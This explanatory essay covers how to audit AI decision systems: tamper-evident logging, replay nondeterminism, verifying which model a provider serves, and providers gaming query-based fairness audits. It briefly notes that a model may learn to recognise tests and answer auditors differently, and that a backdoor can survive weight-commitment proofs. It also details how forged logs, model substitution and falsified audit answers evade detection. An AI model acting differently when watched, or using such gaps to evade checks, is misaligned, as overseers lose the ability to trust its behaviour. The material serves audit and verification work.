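An auditor needs two sampling settings, the temperature and the random seed, to repeat a language model's token choices. Tokens are words or parts of words, and the model produces text from them. At each step it calculates a score for every possible next token, and the server usually picks one of the high-scoring tokens at random. The temperature controls how random the choice is, and at zero the server always takes the token with the highest score.

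*A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) adds human approval requests, intermediate files and snapshots of the system's state to the records worth keeping. *Mandato* (2026), a design for checking agents' actions against digitally signed permissions, also records the chain of permissions that applied to each action and the result of each check. An auditor could then tell whether the second agent had permission when it opened the credit report.

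### Making the log tamper-evident

The bank keeps this log on its own servers, where an employee could edit it. The simplest tamper-evident design is a hash chain, which *aiAuthZ* (2026), a system that decides which actions an agent may take, uses for its log. The software gives each entry a sequence number, hashes that number together with the entry's contents and the previous entry's hash, and stores the result with the entry. Suppose the refusal is entry 41 and someone changes the score in it from 5 to 14. A program that recomputes the chain will get a different hash for entry 41 than the one used in entry 42, and will report the break.

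The employee can get around this by recomputing every hash from entry 41 to the end, which takes a computer seconds even for a million entries. The forged chain then passes every internal check. *aiAuthZ* acknowledges that an auditor can detect such a rewrite only by comparing the chain with a copy of its latest hash held elsewhere, for example in storage that nobody can overwrite.

Checking a single entry against that copy takes a lot of work because the auditor has to follow the chain from the entry to the end. A Merkle tree, a tree of hashes, makes the check much shorter. transparency.dev's *Verifiable data structures* illustrates one with four records, whose hashes are A, B, D and F. Hashing A with B gives C, and hashing D with F gives G. Hashing C with G gives H, the root at the top of the tree. A change to any record changes every hash above it, including the root.

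To prove that record 3 is in the log, the bank gives the auditor the record and two hashes, F and C. The auditor hashes the record to get D, hashes D with F to get G, and hashes C with G to get H, which should equal the root on file. Each doubling of the log adds one hash to the proof, so a log of about a million entries (2^20) needs about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes at 32 bytes each. In a hash chain of that length, the proof for an early entry could require a hash for every later one, or up to 32 megabytes. *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) presents a tree-based log that, according to *Right to History* (2026), needs only 3 kilobytes of proof for 80 million events.

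The bank then signs the root so that it cannot later deny having issued it. But it could still keep two logs and show one to the regulator and the other to the applicant, each with a properly signed root. The scheme therefore needs an outside witness, such as a regulator or a public blockchain, that keeps every root the bank issues. When a new root arrives, the witness can ask for a consistency proof, a short list of hashes showing that the new version of the log extends the old one, as explained in *Key Transparency Protocol* (2025) from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an internet standards body. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* cautions that if an append-only log stays inside the operator's own domain, outsiders must still trust the operator.

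Website security certificates already go into public logs of this kind. Under the IETF's *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (2021), anyone who has a signed timestamp from a log can later demand proof that the log contains the entry, and the operator's failure to supply it is evidence of misconduct. A bank could print a similar receipt on every refusal letter. It would also have to issue roots often, because if it issues one only at midnight, staff can rewrite the day's entries until then.

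Even a perfect chain of roots cannot reveal an event that nobody logged. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), which combines Merkle trees with a blockchain for agents' logs, explicitly excludes completeness from its goals because it protects only the events that reach the recorder. *Mandato* claims that an auditor can verify completeness without trusting the operator. Its chain and timestamped roots can show that nobody later removed an entry, but not that every decision was logged. The bank could narrow this gap by making its letter-printing system reject any decision that lacks a log entry.

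The log also cannot reveal that an entry was false from the start. If a clerk types an income of 20 instead of 50, the hashes will show that the 20 has not been changed since. Only outside evidence, such as the applicant's payslip or their own copy of the form, can show that the figure is wrong.

### Why a replay can give a different answer

An auditor who has full records and reruns a large model's decision may get a different result even if nobody has tampered with anything.

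The cause is rounding. A computer usually keeps about 16 digits of each number and rounds after every addition, so the order of the additions can change the result. For example, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 comes out as 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) comes out as 0.6. If these were three risk scores and a bank refused anyone whose total was above 0.6, it would refuse an applicant when it added from the left and accept the same applicant when it added from the right.

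A server may change the order in which it adds numbers because it processes several users' requests in a batch. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang et al., 2026) illustrates this with a request containing four numbers, a, b, c and d. If the request is alone on the chip, two processors share it and compute (a + b) + (c + d). If three more requests arrive, each processor takes whole requests and adds their numbers one at a time, as ((a + b) + c) + d. The last digits of the applicant's result therefore depend on how many other customers were using the server.

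Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, identifies this as the main reason language models give varying answers at temperature zero. The lab sent the model Qwen3-235B the same request about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses began with the same 102 tokens. Then 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". Because the model generates each token based on the ones before it, a single different token can alter the rest of the text.

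In an agent, the changed token may be part of an action. In *BlockLock*, Qi, Reviriego and colleagues (2026) tested 188 queries that call for a tool and found two where changing the batch changed the tool call. That is only about 1 per cent of a small sample, but a bank that handles 100,000 applications a year could not ignore that rate. Batching can matter even more in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some parts of the network. *DiFR* (2025) notes that other users' requests can affect which parts of such a model handle a given token.

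One remedy is to add the numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. This takes special versions of the kernels, the small programs that run on the chip. With such batch-invariant kernels, Thinking Machines Lab got 1,000 identical answers, but a test job that normally took 26 seconds took 55, or 42 after some improvement. Zhao and colleagues measured losses of up to 74 per cent in throughput, the amount of work a server completes per second. *LLM-42* (2026) reports that a single request that needs a repeatable answer can cut the throughput of its whole batch by 56 per cent. It proposes running at full speed, checking afterwards and redoing any part that fails.

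Zhao and colleagues keep the ordinary kernels and pad every batch to a fixed size while the model generates its answer. This works well when the server is busy but badly when it is quiet, because most of the batch is then padding. They tested repeatability on only 32 prompts per model, with at most eight tokens per answer. Qi and colleagues fix the shape of the calculation only for requests that need protection, which adds less than 1 per cent to the waiting time compared with standard batching in PyTorch, a common machine learning library.

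A setting labelled "deterministic" does not guarantee identical results. Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, require requests with the same prompt and sampling state to produce bit-for-bit identical scores at every output position when the model and configuration are fixed. They tested the repeatable modes of vLLM and SGLang, two widely used programs for running language models. On Llama3.1-8B, vLLM's mode passed every comparison. On Gemma3-4B, with one choice of kernels, it matched in only 193 of 296 comparisons when the batch varied, and in none of 90 when the program split the prompt into pieces of different sizes. A mismatch in the scores may leave the wording of the answer unchanged, but it rules out an exact check. Their own system, which comes with a machine-checked proof, passed all 5,488 comparisons across seven models.

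In *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, Cankaya (2026) leaves the server unchanged and records what determines the rounding. The log must contain the chip model, the exact weights, the way the server split the work across chips, the software versions, and the batch size at each pass through the model. Only the batch size keeps changing, and recording it takes one whole number per pass. With this information, Cankaya's emulator, running on ordinary processors, reproduced every bit of the tested calculations of a small model, Qwen3-4B. The approach fails if a kernel adds numbers in whatever order the processors finish, as Cankaya found in some models with compressed weights.

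| Work | Method | Measured cost | Where the result holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking Machines Lab | Same order of addition for every batch | 42 seconds instead of 26 | Same chip and software |
| Zhao and colleagues | Batches padded to a fixed size | 15–324% more throughput than batch-invariant kernels | Same chip, software and split across chips |
| Qi and colleagues | Fixed shape for protected requests | 0.5–0.8% more waiting time than standard batching | One deployment with a fixed batch size |
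| Qin and colleagues | Fixed kernels and a formal proof | Faster than vLLM's batch-invariant mode, slower than its default | Fixed model and configuration |
| Cankaya | Recording the batch size, then recomputing | One number per pass, plus the recomputation | NVIDIA chips, unless addition order depends on timing |

Most of these guarantees no longer hold once the bank replaces its chips, which may happen before a dispute reaches court. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) reports identical results on three generations of chips, but only for a model's linear layers, which are one part of the calculation. Cankaya's emulator would also help, since it does not need the original hardware. The bank should still log the output, because a later replay can check the logged output but may not be able to recover it if it is missing.

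### Forged and deleted records

Replay is especially useful when several agents contribute to a bad outcome and their owners blame one another. In *Audita*, Du and Chen (2026) designed a record for such disputes and tested it against attacks. Each agent signs every message it sends, cites the earlier messages it acted on, and states the message's intended effect. A recorder collects the messages from a fixed period in a Merkle tree and publishes the signed root. After an accident, the software excludes messages that fail verification and flags missing messages that others cite. It then looks for causes among the remaining messages and reruns the incident without a suspect command to see whether the accident still happens.

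Each agent gets a responsibility grade from 0 to 1, so agents can share responsibility, which is impossible if the method must name a single culprit. Suppose two agents each send a robot a command that would be enough to injure a worker. Removing one command would not prevent the injury, but removing both would, so each agent gets 1/2.

Du and Chen ran their main attacks on simulated factory incidents whose structures were drawn from 42 public records of robot accidents. They measured error as the distance between the reported grades and the true ones, so 0 is perfect. When they added forged messages to the signed and sealed record, every forgery failed verification and the error stayed at 0.000. The same forgeries in an unsigned copy raised the error to as much as 0.365, and an innocent party was blamed in all 450 trials.

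Deleting evidence did more damage to the sealed record, because a signature cannot restore a missing message. When a message is missing, the software gives a range of possible grades instead of a single grade. In all 450 deletion trials, the range included the true grade, and the software flagged every deletion and named the missing message's author. The error never exceeded 0.122.

Insiders with valid keys had more success. Du and Chen programmed an agent to send a harmful command only if an innocent agent's message was present, and to cite that message. This made the innocent agent a real cause of the harm, and the attackers raised its causal grade to 1 in all 600 incidents. The software still did not classify it as culpable, because an agent must also have broken one of its registered rules to be culpable.

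These results come from simulations and assume that nobody steals a signing key and that agents influence one another only through recorded messages. When Du and Chen moved 31 per cent of the coordination outside the recorded messages, 15.7 per cent of the responsibility became invisible, although the software did not assign it to anyone else. Exact replays have to run one at a time on an otherwise idle server, because batching can prevent an exact match even in batch-invariant modes. Without replay, the method's advantage disappears. On 184 logs from an outside benchmark, none of which could be rerun, a reduced version of the method named the right agent 40.8 per cent of the time, while a language model that only read the logs did so 41.3 to 51.1 per cent of the time, depending on how it read them.

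### Keeping records and protecting privacy

The bank's log would contain every applicant's income and past addresses, and the agent's log would also contain credit reports and whatever else the agent had read. The GDPR, the European data protection law, requires organisations to hold no more personal data than they need. It also lets people have their data erased in many cases, which can conflict with using a tamper-evident log because such a log is designed to reveal erasure.

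*Mandato* logs commitments in place of sensitive values, so the bank can later reveal one applicant's income without keeping everyone's details in the log. *Agent Flight Recorder* encrypts the contents of each entry and lets the operator disclose entries one at a time.

*aiAuthZ* also allows erasure. Its hash chain covers fingerprints of the contents rather than the encrypted contents, so the chain can still be verified after the encrypted data is erased. When the retention period ends, the software clears the encrypted data, marks the entry as redacted and logs the redaction. The fingerprints remain, so if the contents are short or easy to guess, each fingerprint needs a secret random value, as in a cryptographic commitment.

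Once the bank erases the applicant's data, it can still prove that it refused an application on 3 March, but nobody can recompute the score from the bank's records. The retention period determines how long a refusal can be reconstructed, and it should be at least as long as the time an applicant has to sue. An applicant who kept his form and the opening key to the commitment could still prove what he had submitted.

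Even a complete log lacks data that the bank never collected. The bank in the mortgage example did not record race, so an auditor could not calculate approval rates by race from the log. The auditor would have to get that information from the applicants or another source, which would create another sensitive file.

### From what happened to why

For the small formula, the records that establish what happened also explain much of why it happened. Recomputing the score with D at 0 shows that the applicant was refused the loan because of the old address. The archived training data might show where the 20 came from. The log cannot show whether the district stands in for race, because that depends on who lives there.

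With an agent, the auditor can rerun the case without the credit report and see whether the refusal still follows. Du and Chen's method relies on the same kind of test, and they describe it as auditing "the event, not the model". It can identify the command that made the difference, but not why a model issued it. It also does not determine blame on its own. When Du and Chen kept the facts the same and changed only the rules the agents had to follow, the finding of culpability changed in 69.8 per cent of cases.

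The agent may have recorded its reasons at the time, but those reasons are also an output, and the auditor would have to establish what caused them. If the agent no longer refuses when it is rerun without the credit report, the report mattered. But the model used billions of weights to get from the report to the refusal, and no log entry shows why one late payment counted for more than ten years of repaid loans.

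## How can an outsider check that the audited model is the one in use?

An auditor examines one set of weights, but the people the system judges get their answers from a server they cannot inspect. Suppose a laboratory tests a large language model for discrimination in January and signs a statement containing the hash of its weights. A bank then rents the model through the provider's API to assess loan applications. The signed statement identifies the file the laboratory examined, but not the file the provider is running for the bank in March. Attaching the hash to every answer would not help, because a server running a different model could attach the same hash.

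Model substitution means serving a different model from the one the provider advertised or an auditor examined. The usual motive is money, since a provider can spend less on chips by serving a smaller model or a quantised copy, whose weights are rounded to fewer digits. It can also swap models for only one request in ten, which saves less but is much harder to notice. Resellers have the same motive, and their customers may have no contact with the original provider.

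### Service integrity

Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *From Models to Services*, a review of security research on rented models, define the property that a substituting provider violates. They call it service integrity. Let M* be the model the customer contracted for and S whatever actually answers. For every request x in the workload, two conditions must hold:

D(S(x), M*(x)) ≤ ε

c(S, x) = π(τ(x))

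In the first condition, S(x) and M*(x) are the probability distributions over the complete answers that S and M* could give, D is the distance measure the contract specifies, and ε allows for harmless rounding differences, such as those batching causes. In the second, τ(x) is the number of tokens the service actually used, π is the published price formula, and c is the bill.

Suppose the contracted model refuses a certain borderline application 70 times in 100, and the model on the server refuses it 78 times. If D is the gap between the refusal rates, then D = 0.08, which breaks a contract with ε = 0.02. An applicant who gets one refusal cannot tell which model produced it, because both usually refuse. The bill is equally hard to check, because most of the tokens may be reasoning that the customer never sees. At $10 per million tokens, a request that uses 3,000 tokens costs 3 cents, but a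 provider that reports 4,000 collects 4 cents.

There is evidence that some services deviate from the published model. Zhou and colleagues describe a study from mid-2024 that compared answers from 31 endpoints (addresses at which a company offers a model) with answers from the weights Meta had published for four Llama models. The answers differed statistically at 11 endpoints.

Little research addresses this problem. Zhou and colleagues classified 120 studies, of which 53 examined whether a model follows its rules, for example when users try to get forbidden answers from it. Seven examined service integrity and five examined accountability, which here means the ability to attribute outputs and audit behaviour. The real imbalance is probably larger, because the reviewers only sampled the work on rule-following but tried to find all the work on the other two topics.

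They also found that customers can do little alone. Ten of the defences they reviewed use cryptography or special hardware against a dishonest provider. All ten need the provider's cooperation, because the evidence has to come from the machine that runs the model. Customers can deploy six other defences themselves, but five of these disguise the customer's own prompts, and only one checks which model is answering.

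### Testing the answers

An auditor can use model equality testing to check whether an API serves the audited model. The auditor sends the same prompts to the API and to a trusted copy of the weights, collects several answers from each, and scores every pair of answers for similarity, for instance by the share of positions at which the two texts match. If both sets come from the same model, an API answer should resemble an answer from the trusted copy about as closely as it resembles another API answer. Suppose the average similarity is 0.60 among the API's answers, 0.62 among the trusted copy's answers and 0.55 between the two sets. The auditor computes 0.60 + 0.62 − 2 × 0.55 = 0.12, where identical models would give a figure near 0, and then checks whether chance could explain the gap.

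Zhou and colleagues report that the test detected a range of distortions with a median power of 77.4 per cent, using an average of ten samples per prompt. Power is the probability that a test flags an endpoint that really differs.

An endpoint that serves the audited model can still give different answers, because providers choose their own temperature, add penalties that discourage repeated words, and insert default system prompts, usually without documenting these choices. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) presents a test that tries to allow for them. The test assumes that a change of settings shifts all the answers together, while sending some requests to another model adds individual answers that look odd.

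The auditor feeds each returned answer through the claimed model and measures how surprising its tokens are. A token to which the model gave a probability of 1 in 8 has a surprisal of ln 8, or about 2.1. The software adds up the surprisal of the whole answer, subtracts the total expected from the model's probabilities, and divides by the standard deviation. An answer with a total of 61, an expected total of 40 and a standard deviation of 6 scores 3.5. The software then finds the single temperature that brings the sum of the batch's scores closest to zero, rescores the answers at that temperature, and counts those above 3.

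If the scores followed a bell curve, about one in 740 answers from the true model would score above 3. The share is higher in real settings, so Mei and colleagues generated answers from the true model under 16 to 19 legitimate configurations and based the limit on the configuration with the most scores above 3. For short answers from the model Qwen3.8-27B, the limit was 7 in 200.

On 26 endpoints classed as honest, the test's false-alarm rate never exceeded 6.9 per cent. When a substitute answered 10 per cent of 200 requests, the test's power was at least 69 per cent in 13 of 16 combinations of model, substitute and type of request. An adapted version of model equality testing, calibrated on the same legitimate configurations, had no power against the main substitutes in the short-answer tests. The 77.4 per cent figure therefore cannot be assumed to hold for a provider that swaps models occasionally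 and whose settings are unknown.

Legitimate settings can also look like fraud. When Mei and colleagues left word penalties out of the list of legitimate configurations, the test flagged the Qwen developer's own endpoint in 26.9 per cent of short-answer audits. It flagged another provider, which openly adds its own system prompt, in 79 per cent of short-answer audits and 99 per cent of long-answer ones. An alarm is therefore a reason to ask the provider about its settings before accusing it of fraud.

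A substitute that is closely related to the audited model can escape detection. The previous release, Qwen3.6-27B, served from the developer's platform, went almost undetected in long answers, with a power of only 7 per cent even when it handled a quarter of 400 requests. This is a serious gap for auditors, because a provider that updates its model after the audit is also running a closely related model.

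API-TAIL needs the claimed model's weights, which the owners of closed models keep secret. *KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) instead uses the official API as the reference and tests whether a reseller matches it. The test questions cover facts so obscure that the official model can only just recall them, or reliably gets them wrong. If the genuine model always gives the height of a minor hill as 412 metres, that answer helps identify it even if the hill is 380 metres high, because a different model will probably give another number.

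The auditor first asks the official API the same questions again to measure how often its answers differ from the earlier ones. Suppose 20 of 200 answers differ. The method takes a cautious upper estimate of that rate, here 16 per cent, and flags a reseller only if a model with that rate would produce at least as many mismatches less than 5 per cent of the time. In this example, 42 mismatches would be enough.

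Fang and colleagues tested 16 commercial endpoints against one another and caught all 155 substitutions that would have made economic sense. They had no false alarms in 16 trials with the genuine model, or in 30 more under varied settings. The first 16 trials alone are consistent with a true false-alarm rate as high as 17 per cent. On six real platforms, 7 of 28 endpoints failed to match their references. An audit of GPT-6 Astra cost about $0.67.

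Because the method uses the official API as its reference, it cannot detect a change that the official provider makes to the model after an audit. The reseller's answers and the reference answers would change together and still match. An auditor could avoid this by recording the reference answers while it controls the audited model. It would still have to keep the questions secret, because a reseller that recognised them could pass them to the genuine model.

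### Sampling the computation

A cooperative provider can supply evidence from inside the model. In TOPLOC, a method described by Zhou and colleagues, the provider publishes each answer with fingerprints of the model's activations, the numbers that each layer of a neural network passes to the next. A verifier who has the weights repeats the calculation and compares the results. TOPLOC uses a locality-sensitive hash, which gives similar fingerprints for similar numbers, so it tolerates rounding, whereas an ordinary hash would change completely if the last digit of one activation changed. It can still detect a changed model, prompt or level of precision.

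Checking every answer in this way would be expensive. Guo, Qu and colleagues (2026) check only a few in *IMMACULATE*, reasoning that a provider gains little money by cheating rarely. The provider commits in advance to the full-precision model and, while serving requests, to the scores from which it picks each token. An auditor posing as an ordinary customer sends requests and, after receiving the answers, demands a proof of how far the recorded scores are from those the committed model would have given for the same tokens. Rounding produces small, stable distances. Substituting another model makes them much larger, and using cruder number formats makes them more spread out.

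The number of checks depends on how often the provider cheats, not on how many customers it has. Suppose it substitutes a share α of answers, a check recognises a substituted answer with probability d, and the auditor accepts a probability η of missing the fraud altogether. The auditor then needs

N = ln η / ln(1 − α × d)

requests. With α = 0.1, a very weak check with d = 0.01, and η = 0.05, N is about 3,000. A large service may handle billions of requests a day, and Guo and colleagues measured a loss of under 1 per cent in throughput.

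The method stops working when the provider rarely substitutes another model. By the same formula, N rises to about 300,000 if the provider does so for only one request in a thousand. Guo and colleagues assume that the provider wants to save money, cheats on at least 10 per cent of requests and cannot tell the auditor from other customers. A bank that wanted a harsher model for a small group of applicants would have another motive and could use it for well under 10 per cent of requests.

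Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Trusting What You Cannot See*, also sample parts of the calculation. Their system, AFTUNE, divides the model's layers into blocks. The provider stores the numbers passed between blocks and sends the customer hashes of those numbers. Later the customer picks some blocks, and a protected area of one of the provider's chips recomputes them without revealing the weights. If someone has tampered with 100 of 1,000 blocks and the customer picks 10 at random, the chance of picking at least one tampered block is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65 per cent. The customer must keep the choice secret until the hashes have arrived, or the provider could compute only the chosen blocks honestly.

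Rounding limits this method too. Jin and colleagues found that in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format common in AI, honest recomputation differed so much from the original that an attacker could hide changes within the tolerance. A 32-bit format cut the differences by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 but takes twice the memory.

### Proving the whole calculation

A zero-knowledge proof can cover every step of the computation behind one answer without revealing the model's weights. *NanoZK* (Wang, 2026) describes a procedure in which the provider first publishes a commitment to the weights. The auditor then supplies an input and receives the answer with proofs for each layer of the model. The auditor checks that every proof refers to the committed weights and that each layer's input is the previous layer's output, and rejects the answer if any check fails.

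The auditor does not repeat the calculation, and a technique called sumcheck explains how that is possible. Take the function h(x, y) = 2x + 3y + xy and the claim that its values add up to 11 when x and y can each be 0 or 1. (The four values are 0, 2, 3 and 6.)

1. The prover adds up over y only and sends the result, q(x) = 5x + 3. The auditor checks that q(0) + q(1) = 3 + 8 = 11.
2. The auditor picks a random x, say 4. Since q(4) = 23, the prover must now show that h(4, 0) + h(4, 1) = 23.
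3. The prover sends h(4, y) = 7y + 8. The auditor checks that 8 + 15 = 23 and picks a random y, say 5.
4. All that remains is to confirm one value, h(4, 5) = 43.

A prover who claimed a total of 12 would have to send a false formula in step 1, such as 6x + 3. It matches the true one only at x = 0, so using a number drawn at random from a huge range would almost certainly expose the lie by the last step. Each round halves the work, so a sum of a million terms takes about 20 rounds. Neural networks consist largely of such sums, with weights multiplied by activations. The prover can supply the final value by opening the commitment to the weights at that one point, without showing the rest.

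Producing the proof is the step that takes the most computing. In *zkComposer*, Sanjaya, Giannoula and colleagues (2026) timed zkGPT, a proof system for GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. On a machine with 192 processor cores, generating a response took 94.55 milliseconds, while the proof for 64 tokens took 147.7 seconds, about 1,560 times as long. The proof also needed 240.5 gigabytes of memory, and using more than 16 threads made it no faster because the processors were waiting for data. They then split the proof into linked pieces that run in parallel, which made it up to 6.84 times faster. If that maximum speedup applied here, the proof would still take about 230 times as long as the response.

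Xia, Xu and Wang explain why in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026). AI chips are built for 8- or 16-bit numbers, whereas many proof systems calculate with integers of about 256 bits. The proof must also account for every intermediate value, and together these values take up far more space than the model.

In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026) avoid most of this computation by accepting a weaker guarantee. They ran zkLLM, a full proof system, on the 7-billion-parameter model Llama-2-7B, and one proof took 388.3 seconds. Their protocol committed to all the activations in 5.8 milliseconds, about 67,000 times faster. However, it sends about 3.4 megabytes of evidence, compared with 183 kilobytes for zkLLM.

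The auditor picks a random output neuron, then a random neuron feeding into it, and so on back to the input. For each chosen neuron, the auditor checks a single sum. If two neurons with activations 2 and 3 feed into the chosen neuron with weights 0.5 and −0.2, the result should be 0.5 × 2 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.4 before the network applies its fixed non-linear function. Activations from another model will usually fail at least one of these checks.

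The protocol's formal guarantee, "other-model soundness", covers a provider that runs a sufficiently different model and honestly reports that model's activations, but not one that invents them. One random path has only a 1 in 4,096 chance of catching a change to a single neuron in a layer of 4,096. Anchuri and colleagues tried several ways of forging activations, and none worked in about 3.5 million path checks on Llama-2-7B, but they leave full protection for language models as an open problem. The main language-model experiment compared a chat model with the base model it came from, so it provides little evidence about quantised copies. The protocol also reveals the weights along each path, so it isn't zero-knowledge.

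Full proofs have become much faster during 2026. Xia and colleagues list DeepProve at up to 174 tokens a minute for GPT-2, and Attestable, a commercial system, at 53 tokens a second for Gemma 4 31B on a single H100 chip. Attestable is thus about 18 times as fast on a model 250 times as large, although DeepProve ran on ordinary processors. At 53 tokens a second, a proof could keep up with a live conversation, and the old objection that proofs take minutes would no longer hold. However, this figure is for one request at a time, while commercial servers handle many at once. Attestable was also not among the six systems that Xia and colleagues measured themselves.

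The auditor must also know which version of the model the proof covers. Guo and colleagues point out that systems such as zkLLM and zkGPT work only with whole numbers, so the provider must first convert the model. If the laboratory tested the original in January, the proof covers a slightly different model from the one it tested, so the laboratory should test the converted version.

### Letting the chip vouch for the model

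A trusted execution environment is a protected area of a chip that even the machine's owner should not be able to read or alter. When software starts there, the chip hashes it and signs the hash with a key from the manufacturer, producing a signed statement called an attestation. The auditor checks the signature and compares the hash with the one from the audit. An encrypted connection that ends inside the protected area then shows that the answers come from that software. The hash has to cover the weights as well as the program, because otherwise an approved program could load any model.

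Zhou and colleagues report that attestation slows most language-model queries by under 7 per cent on NVIDIA's Hopper chips, while Guo and colleagues cite a slowdown of about 20 per cent. Apple already uses attestation in its Private Cloud Compute service and publishes the software images so that outsiders can compare them with the attested software.

The auditor has to trust the chip's manufacturer. Researchers have repeatedly found ways to extract secrets from chips' protected areas by observing side effects such as timing. The provider also usually has physical access to the machine, which may make it possible to attack the chip itself.

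| Check | What goes in | What comes out | Whom the auditor must trust | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests on answers | API answers, plus the weights or a reference API | A statistical verdict on the endpoint | Whoever supplies the reference | Unusual settings, close relatives of the model |
| Fingerprints and spot checks | The provider's commitments, plus a recomputation or proof | Evidence about the sampled requests | Whoever recomputes, or the proof method | Rare cheating, rounding tolerance |
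| Zero-knowledge proofs | A commitment to the weights, the input, the answer and the proof | Near-certainty about one answer | The cryptography and whoever checked the commitment | Cost, converted models |
| Trusted execution environments | A signed attestation and the audited hash | Evidence of what the chip loaded | The chip's manufacturer | Flaws in the chip, physical attack |

A bank that rents a model can use only the methods in the first row. A regulator could require providers to supply evidence for the other methods. But Zhou and colleagues examined seven groups of laws and standards, including the EU AI Act, and none requires that customers be able to verify which model handled their request. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) rated twenty ways of governing AI models while they are in use and found commercial technology in production for fifteen. But that rating assumes the deployer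 cooperates, and Ansari judged none of the twenty adequate against a highly capable state.

### What a valid proof leaves open

Even if every answer came with a flawless proof that took no extra resources to produce, the proof would establish only that the committed model turned this input into this answer. The small loan model would therefore still pass with its district penalty in place.

A proof therefore does not show that a model is fair, safe or hard to manipulate. Wang explicitly leaves out adversarial examples, data poisoning and how the model was trained. If someone planted a backdoor before the provider committed to the weights, the proofs would remain valid while the backdoor was in use.

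Anchuri and colleagues assume that someone computed the commitment correctly at the end of training. A provider that committed to the wrong file would pass every later check, so the laboratory should compute the commitment itself from the weights it tests. The bank's system prompt needs its own commitment because it also affects decisions.

Within those limits, the link to the audit helps an auditor detect updates. If the provider updates the model in February, its answers no longer match the January commitment, so the auditor knows that nobody has tested the new version. API-TAIL could easily miss such an update. But even the audited model may answer an auditor's questions differently from a customer's, because it may have learned to recognise tests.

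## Can an audit based on queries be trusted if the provider games it?

In 2024 Japanese regulators searched Meta's Ad Library, a public database of Facebook and Instagram ads, to check how well the company dealt with fraudulent advertising. Meta worked out which keywords and celebrity names people in Japan were using to find scam ads there. According to a Reuters investigation republished by Carrier Management (2025), Meta's staff then ran the same searches repeatedly and deleted the ads that looked fraudulent. Eventually they found fewer than 100 such ads in a week, and none in the last four days of it. A prominent legislator praised the improvement, and Japan did not introduce the identity checks on advertisers that Meta had feared.

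In internal documents cited by Reuters, Meta staff wrote of making problem ads "not findable" for "regulators, investigators, and journalists". Meta later compiled lists of likely search terms for other countries. Its spokesperson said this was not misleading, because ads deleted from the library also disappear from Meta's platforms. The deletions did spare people those scams, but regulators were treating their search results as a sample, and the results no longer represented the ads they had not searched for. *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*, the Pulitzer Prizes' page for the winning series, includes an internal estimate from December 2024 that Meta's users worldwide saw 15 billion "higher risk" scam ads a day.

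An auditor who tests a model through its API has the same problem as one who searches the Ad Library database, which is that the provider can see the questions.

### The audit as a game

*Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh et al., 2026) treats the black-box audit as a game. The auditor sends inputs to the model and calculates some measure from the answers. The provider knows what the auditor is measuring and that an audit is under way, since regulators usually announce audits. It wants to pass without changing the model its customers use, so it may replace some of the model's answers with false ones, which, unlike model substitution, doesn't require a second model.

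Most of this research measures demographic parity, which holds when two groups receive favourable decisions at the same rate. The gap between them is

d = (share of group 1 approved) − (share of group 0 approved)

and the provider passes if the size of the gap, |d|, is no more than a tolerance ε. The measure is convenient because the auditor needs only the answers and each person's group. It takes no account of whether the applicants could repay, so a gap does not prove discrimination, and a bank with no gap may still be approving the wrong people in one of the groups. Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues (2025), in *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge*, call it the easiest fairness measure for a platform to manipulate, because it depends only on outcomes.

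Suppose an auditor submits 400 loan applications, 200 from each of two groups, and the bank's model approves 120 from one group and 98 from the other. The approval rates are 60 and 49 per cent, a gap of 11 percentage points. If the audit allows a gap of up to 10 points, the bank fails by one point. Each changed answer moves a group's rate by half a point, so the bank can pass by falsifying two answers.

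Godinot and colleagues prove the general rule. A changed answer affects only one group's rate, and it has the largest effect in the smaller group, where it moves the rate by 1 divided by the group's size, n_min. To pass, a provider must therefore change at least

m = (|d| − ε) × n_min

answers, rounded up. With 360 applicants from one group and 40 from the other, a single false answer could move the gap by 0.025 and hide the same excess of 0.01. Auditors should therefore try to include similar numbers from both groups, even if one group is rare in the population.

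To catch false answers, the auditor can include canaries, which are queries whose true answers it already knows. Suppose the provider changes m of the n answers, the auditor has k canaries, and each canary has a probability q of looking like an ordinary query to the provider. Then

chance of detection = 1 − (1 − q × m/n)^k

In the example, m is 2 and n is 400. If q is 0.8, each canary has a 0.4 per cent chance of exposing the provider, and five canaries together have about a 2 per cent chance. Fifty would raise it only to 18 per cent.

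Ordinary audits are stronger than these figures suggest. With 200 applicants in each group, chance typically moves the measured gap by about 0.05, so an audit of this size could not establish an excess of 0.01 even if the provider were honest. To hide an excess of 0.10, the provider must change 20 answers, and an auditor using 50 canaries would catch this 87 per cent of the time.

But good canaries are hard to get. Godinot and colleagues suggest paying crowd workers to label them or sending the queries to the provider's public API. Crowd workers can give the correct answer, but the auditor needs to know what the model would answer. One model Godinot and colleagues tested, which predicts whether American defendants will reoffend, was right only 67 per cent of the time, so an honest provider would contradict about a third of correctly labelled canaries. The public API gives the model's own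 answers, but only if the provider does not recognise the auditor there too.

### Hiding which answers the auditor reads

Godinot and colleagues propose a protocol that stops the provider from tailoring its answers to the audit set:

1. The auditor and the provider agree on a large candidate set, say 2,000 loan applications.
2. The provider runs its model on all 2,000, stores the answers in a table and sends the auditor a cryptographic commitment to the table, so that it cannot change an answer later.
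3. The auditor picks 400 applications at random, adds its canaries, and retrieves those answers from the table without revealing which ones it is reading.
4. The auditor calculates the gap and checks the canaries.

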